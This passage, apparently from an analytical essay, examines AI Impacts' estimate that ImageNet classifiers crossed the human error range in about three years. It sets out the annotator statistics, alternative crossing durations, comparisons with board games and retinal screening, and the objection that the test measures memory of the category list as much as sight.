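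| Who | Practice photographs | Photographs scored | Top-5 error (%) | Rough 95 percent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five untrained people | none | not stated | 11 to 26, median 19 | 11 to 26 (for the median) |
| A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0 | 8.0 to 16.0 |
| A1 (Karpathy) | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1 | 4.0 to 6.2 |
| A1 and A2 combined | as above | 204 | 2.4 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

A1 missed 76 of 1,500 photographs, which gives a standard error of 0.57 percentage points by the formula used for the 2015 results, and an interval of 4.0 to 6.2 percent (1.96 standard errors either way). The interval for the untrained people runs from the lowest of their five scores to the highest. The chance that five randomly chosen people all fall on the same side of the population's median is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, so this range would contain the median 94 percent of the time. But AI Impacts acknowledges that its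 five people were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A1 beat GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, which had a 6.8 percent error on the same 1,500 photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues tested the difference as if the two scores came from separate samples and got a p-value of 0.022. The paired test used for the 2015 ranking gives stronger evidence. The published counts imply that A1 was right on 72 photographs that GoogLeNet got wrong, and GoogLeNet was right on 46 that A1 got wrong. The difference of 26 is 2.4 times the typical chance difference of about 11 (√118). The crossing had therefore probably not ended by August 2014, when GoogLeNet's result came out.

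The combined score of 2.4 percent is much less useful. Russakovsky and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if either annotator had labelled it correctly, which allows the pair up to ten guesses instead of five. A real pair would have to settle on five without knowing the answer. The organisers call this combined annotator "optimistic". It missed 5 of the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, and the organisers thought two of those five were labelled wrongly in the dataset.

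On 14 February 2015, after networks had beaten his score, Karpathy added a note to his essay warning that "Human accuracy is not a point". People can lower their error by working harder, so his 5.1 percent and his labmates' 15 percent are two points on a curve of error against effort. Based on which of his own mistakes would be easiest to fix, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3 percent, and he gave 2 percent as an optimistic lower bound.

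### How AI Impacts arrived at three years

AI Impacts uses the untrained median of 19 percent as the lower limit of the human range and A1's 5.1 percent as the upper limit. AlexNet passed the lower limit in 2012 and ResNet passed the upper limit in 2015, a difference of 3 calendar years. This measure is coarse, because a crossing that took 25 months and one that took 47 could both give a difference of 3.

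The scores it cites for the two systems are odd, but they don't affect the years. For AlexNet it uses 15.3 percent, the score with outside data, though the official 16.42 percent is also below 19 percent. For ResNet it uses one network's validation score of 4.49 percent instead of the official 3.57 percent.

The choice of ResNet as the endpoint matters more, because the same Microsoft researchers had already reported 4.94 percent in February 2015, in a paper whose title included the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". Counting from October 2012, when AlexNet's result came out, the crossing took 28 months (2.3 years) if it ended with that paper, or 38 months (3.2 years) if it ended with ResNet.

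The first score below 5.1 percent did come in February, but the claim in the title was premature. The network's lead over A1 was 0.16 percentage points, less than a third of the standard error of A1's score. The 4.49 percent that AI Impacts uses is only about one standard error below A1's score. The contest entry of 3.57 percent was the first of these results to fall below A1's whole interval. The best estimate of the crossing time is therefore 2.3 years if the crossing ended when a machine first scored lower than A1, or 3.2 years if it ended when a machine was clearly better.

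### Durations for other limits

The next table dates each crossing by the month the results became public. For the 2015 contest, it uses December, the month of the ResNet paper.

| Lower limit (%) | Passed by | Upper limit (%) | Passed by | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (untrained median) | AlexNet, October 2012 | 5.1 (A1) | Microsoft's paper, February 2015 | 2.3 |
| 19 | AlexNet, October 2012 | 5.1 (A1) | ResNet, December 2015 | 3.2 |
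| 12.0 (A2) | Clarifai, November 2013 | 5.1 (A1) | Microsoft's paper, February 2015 | 1.3 |
| 12.0 (A2) | Clarifai, November 2013 | 5.1 (A1) | ResNet, December 2015 | 2.1 |
| 19 | AlexNet, October 2012 | 3 (Karpathy's guess for a group) | Trimps-Soushen, September 2016 | 3.9 |
| 19 | AlexNet, October 2012 | 2.4 (A1 and A2 combined) | WMW, July 2017 | 4.8 |
| 19 | AlexNet, October 2012 | 2 (Karpathy's lower bound) | no contest entry | more than 4.8 |

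Moving the upper limit from 5.1 to 2.4 percent doubles the first duration, partly because the winning error fell more slowly after 2015. It also brings the limit closer to the error floor set by bad labels. If that floor is between 1 and 1.5 percent, bad labels would account for at least half the mistakes of a perfectly trained person with a 2 percent error rate.

The crossing is shortest when it starts from A2's error of 12.0 percent, but A2 was not a beginner. A2 had practised on 100 photographs, and the organisers describe both annotators as experts. A crossing measured from A2 therefore covers the range between a person with a little training and a person with a lot.

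### Which durations survive the uncertainty

An error of a full percentage point in A1's score, which sets the 5.1 percent limit, would shift the end of the crossing by less than a year, because networks were improving so fast in 2015. If A1's true error were 6.2 percent, the top of the interval, the crossing would have ended slightly earlier. He and colleagues list a result of 5.98 percent from the Chinese company Baidu as the latest one before theirs, so a network passed 6.2 percent between August 2014 and February 2015. If the true error were 4.0 percent, ResNet would mark the end. Across the whole interval, the crossing that began with AlexNet took between about 2 and 3.2 years.

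The lower limit is less certain. AlexNet is the first winner below any limit between 16.42 and 25.8 percent, so the entry date stays at October 2012 if the true median for untrained people is in that span. Some of the five people's scores fall above the span and some below it. A limit of 26 percent would move the entry back to the 2011 winner, whose error was 25.8 percent, and lengthen the crossing to between 3.3 and 4.2 years. A limit of 11 percent would move the entry to GoogLeNet in 2014 and shorten the crossing to between 0.5 and 1.3 years. Both limits are extreme assumptions, because they treat the worst or the best of the five people as typical.

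The other durations are less certain. A2 labeled only 258 photographs, so A2's true error could be anywhere from 8 to 16 percent, and the crossing from A2 to A1 could have taken from six months to two years. The combined score of 2.4 percent is too uncertain to give a useful date. The crossing would have ended in February 2015 if the pair's true error were 5.6 percent, but it would not have ended during the contest if that error were 0.8 percent.

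### AlexNet jumped over the lower limit

No winning system had an error close to 19 percent. The 2011 winner was 6.8 points above it and AlexNet was 2.6 points below. Because of this gap, the entry date depends very little on the exact limit, but the count of years also starts late. On a proportional scale, AlexNet had already covered 11 percent of the distance from 19 to 5.1 percent when its result appeared.

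A different calculation avoids the problem by using the rate of progress. If the error falls by a share $r$ each year, the time to go from an error of $E_{\text{in}}$ to one of $E_{\text{out}}$ is

$$T = \frac{\ln(E_{\text{in}}/E_{\text{out}})}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

Crossing from 19 to 5.1 percent required the error to fall by a factor of 3.7. In the 3.1 years between the submission deadlines of the 2012 and 2015 contests, the winning error fell by an average of 39 percent a year. At that rate the crossing takes 2.7 years, between the two estimates based on dates, 2.3 and 3.2 years. At the rate of the 2011 contest, when the error fell by only 8.5 percent, it would have taken about 15 years.

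The 2011 rate comes from a single pair of contests, so the 15-year figure is only a rough illustration. In the formula, crossing time depends on both the width of the human range and the speed of progress. The range was as wide in 2011 as in 2013. The winning error crossed it in under three years because convolutional networks arrived just as the error reached the range's upper edge.

### Does AI pass quickly from novice to expert?

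AI Impacts collected crossing times because of a dispute about how much warning people will have before AI systems overtake experts. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes one view, defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost next to each other on a scale of all possible minds. If that is right, a program that does a job as well as a beginner might outperform every expert soon afterwards. If the human range is wide, people should have years of warning.

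The main argument for a narrow human range is that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so the engineering needed to get from a mediocre mind to an excellent one may be small. ImageNet fits this argument. By AI Impacts' count, image classification took more than 14 years to reach the untrained human level and only 3 more to reach the trained one. The 14 years start with a 1998 network for reading documents, a different task, so the contrast is less exact than it looks. Still, the whole ImageNet crossing came after the switch to neural networks, which later AI systems are more likely to resemble than the hand-designed programs of earlier decades.

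The case for a wide range rests mostly on games, where the crossings took decades.

- **Chess** programs took around 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts.
- **Draughts** programs took about 38 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the beginner level to around 1956 and the superhuman level to 1994.
- **Go** programs took more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts them at beginner level before 1987 and at superhuman level in 2017.

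The argument from similar brains also has a gap. AI Impacts points out that each generation adds harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. People can therefore differ a lot in ability while sharing the same basic design, just as two cars of the same model can perform differently if one has a broken part. An engineer can't judge how hard it is to build the better car from the fact that one broken part separates them. Runners' bodies also have nearly the same design, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

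AI Impacts accepts that board games may be unusual. A medical task that, like ImageNet, involves classifying images is harder for people who expect fast crossings to dismiss. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson looks at programs that examine photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Eye doctors in the studies she averaged caught 82 percent of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95 percent of the healthy ones. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4 percent and cleared 83.5 percent. A Google system matched the doctors in late 2016, catching 97.5 percent and clearing 93.4 percent at one of its settings.

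Johnson concludes that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart. Either way, the programs took longer to cross the top end of the human range than ImageNet systems took to cross what AI Impacts treats as the whole range, so the crossing is not always fast on image tasks. However, most of those twenty years came before convolutional networks were widely used, so this case is also consistent with the method mattering more than the task.

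These durations are hard to compare because the upper limits are so different. A world chess champion is the best of millions of players and has trained for decades, whereas the ImageNet "expert" is one researcher with about 33 hours of practice and labelling. AI Impacts says nobody knows what a highly talented and trained person would score, because labelling ImageNet photographs is not a popular activity.

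Progress on any task can look fast when it is measured over only part of the human range. In the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, programs took two or three years to go from the level of lower champions to beating the world's best. AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range is at least four times as wide as that, which would make the full crossing take a decade or more. ImageNet's 3 years may also cover only part of the range, but extending the range to 3 percent error, Karpathy's guess for a group of experts, adds only about a year.

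Better evidence is scarce because it requires scores for beginners as well as experts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which covers five areas including image classification and poker, notes that researchers have tested some programs only against experts. For those tasks, nobody can say when the program passed beginner level.

ImageNet therefore supports only the claim that machines using a new method can go from an untrained person's score to a trained person's in about three years. It is poor evidence that the human range is narrow in general, since crossing the same range would have taken about 15 years at the earlier pace. The games are also poor evidence about future systems, since most of their crossings used older methods. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be less informative if AI systems began to improve themselves, because progress would then come from a different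 source.

### Remembering categories and recognising objects

The strongest objection to using these human scores is that the test measures memory as well as sight. A person may recognise a letter opener in a photograph and still fail to find its category among 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the most common mistake among untrained people is not realising that the right category exists.

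The annotators' mistakes show how large this effect is. A2 overlooked the correct category in almost half of the photographs they got wrong. The organisers attribute 18 of A1's 76 mistakes to not knowing that a category existed and 28 to confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog.

| Annotator | Official error (%) | Error without overlooked categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
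| A1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

Removing the errors caused by overlooked categories makes the crossing end later, because ResNet was the first winner below 3.9 percent. It also makes the range much narrower, and networks went from 6.2 to 3.9 percent in roughly a year. A2's official error is 2.4 times A1's, but the corrected error is only 1.6 times as high, so a good part of the apparent gap between the lightly trained and the well-trained person was knowledge of the list. No one has published a similar breakdown for the five untrained people, but overlooked categories probably caused at least as large a share of their errors as of A2's.

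One reply is that networks have to learn the categories too, and that knowing the names is part of the task, just as a chess player's memory for openings counts towards their rating. This is a good answer if the question is when a machine could do a particular job better than a person, but it doesn't justify the broader claim that machines could see better than people in 2015. Kaiming He and colleagues, whose own system missed 49 percent of the letter openers, warned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

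One way to test the objection is to train people until they know the list. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) did this with five of the paper's authors. They trained for about two months, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and could look at 100 example pictures for each category while they worked. Each then labelled 1,000 validation photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the paper's authors had collected by nearly the same method as the original.

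The team also changed the scoring. Each person or network had one guess per photograph, which counted as correct if it named any category that applied. On the validation photographs, the five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent. The best network, which had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5 percent. The five people beat the networks of early 2015, when Microsoft first reported an error rate below A1's, by 3 to 9 points.

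On this measure the crossing took far longer than three years. Shankar and colleagues describe the best networks of 2020 as "on par" with their best labeller, which would put the end of the crossing more than seven years after AlexNet. Even that may be too early, because the best labeller was significantly more accurate than the best network in their statistical test (p = 0.037). On the newer photographs the network's score fell to 89.6 percent, below those of all five people, which hardly changed.

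The comparison may favour the people somewhat, because three of the five had helped decide which labels were correct for these photographs. Those three stayed away from the images for six months before the test, and the two who had never seen them scored 95.7 and 97.3 percent, so memory of the answers can't explain the result. A larger problem is that nobody has scored untrained people by the new rule, so the date when the curve entered the human range is unknown.

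Even after training, all five labellers mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, which suggests that similar animals remained difficult to tell apart for people who knew the list. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, where the main difficulty had been finding the right name, the best labeller reached 99 percent accuracy on the validation photographs, compared with 95 percent for the best network.
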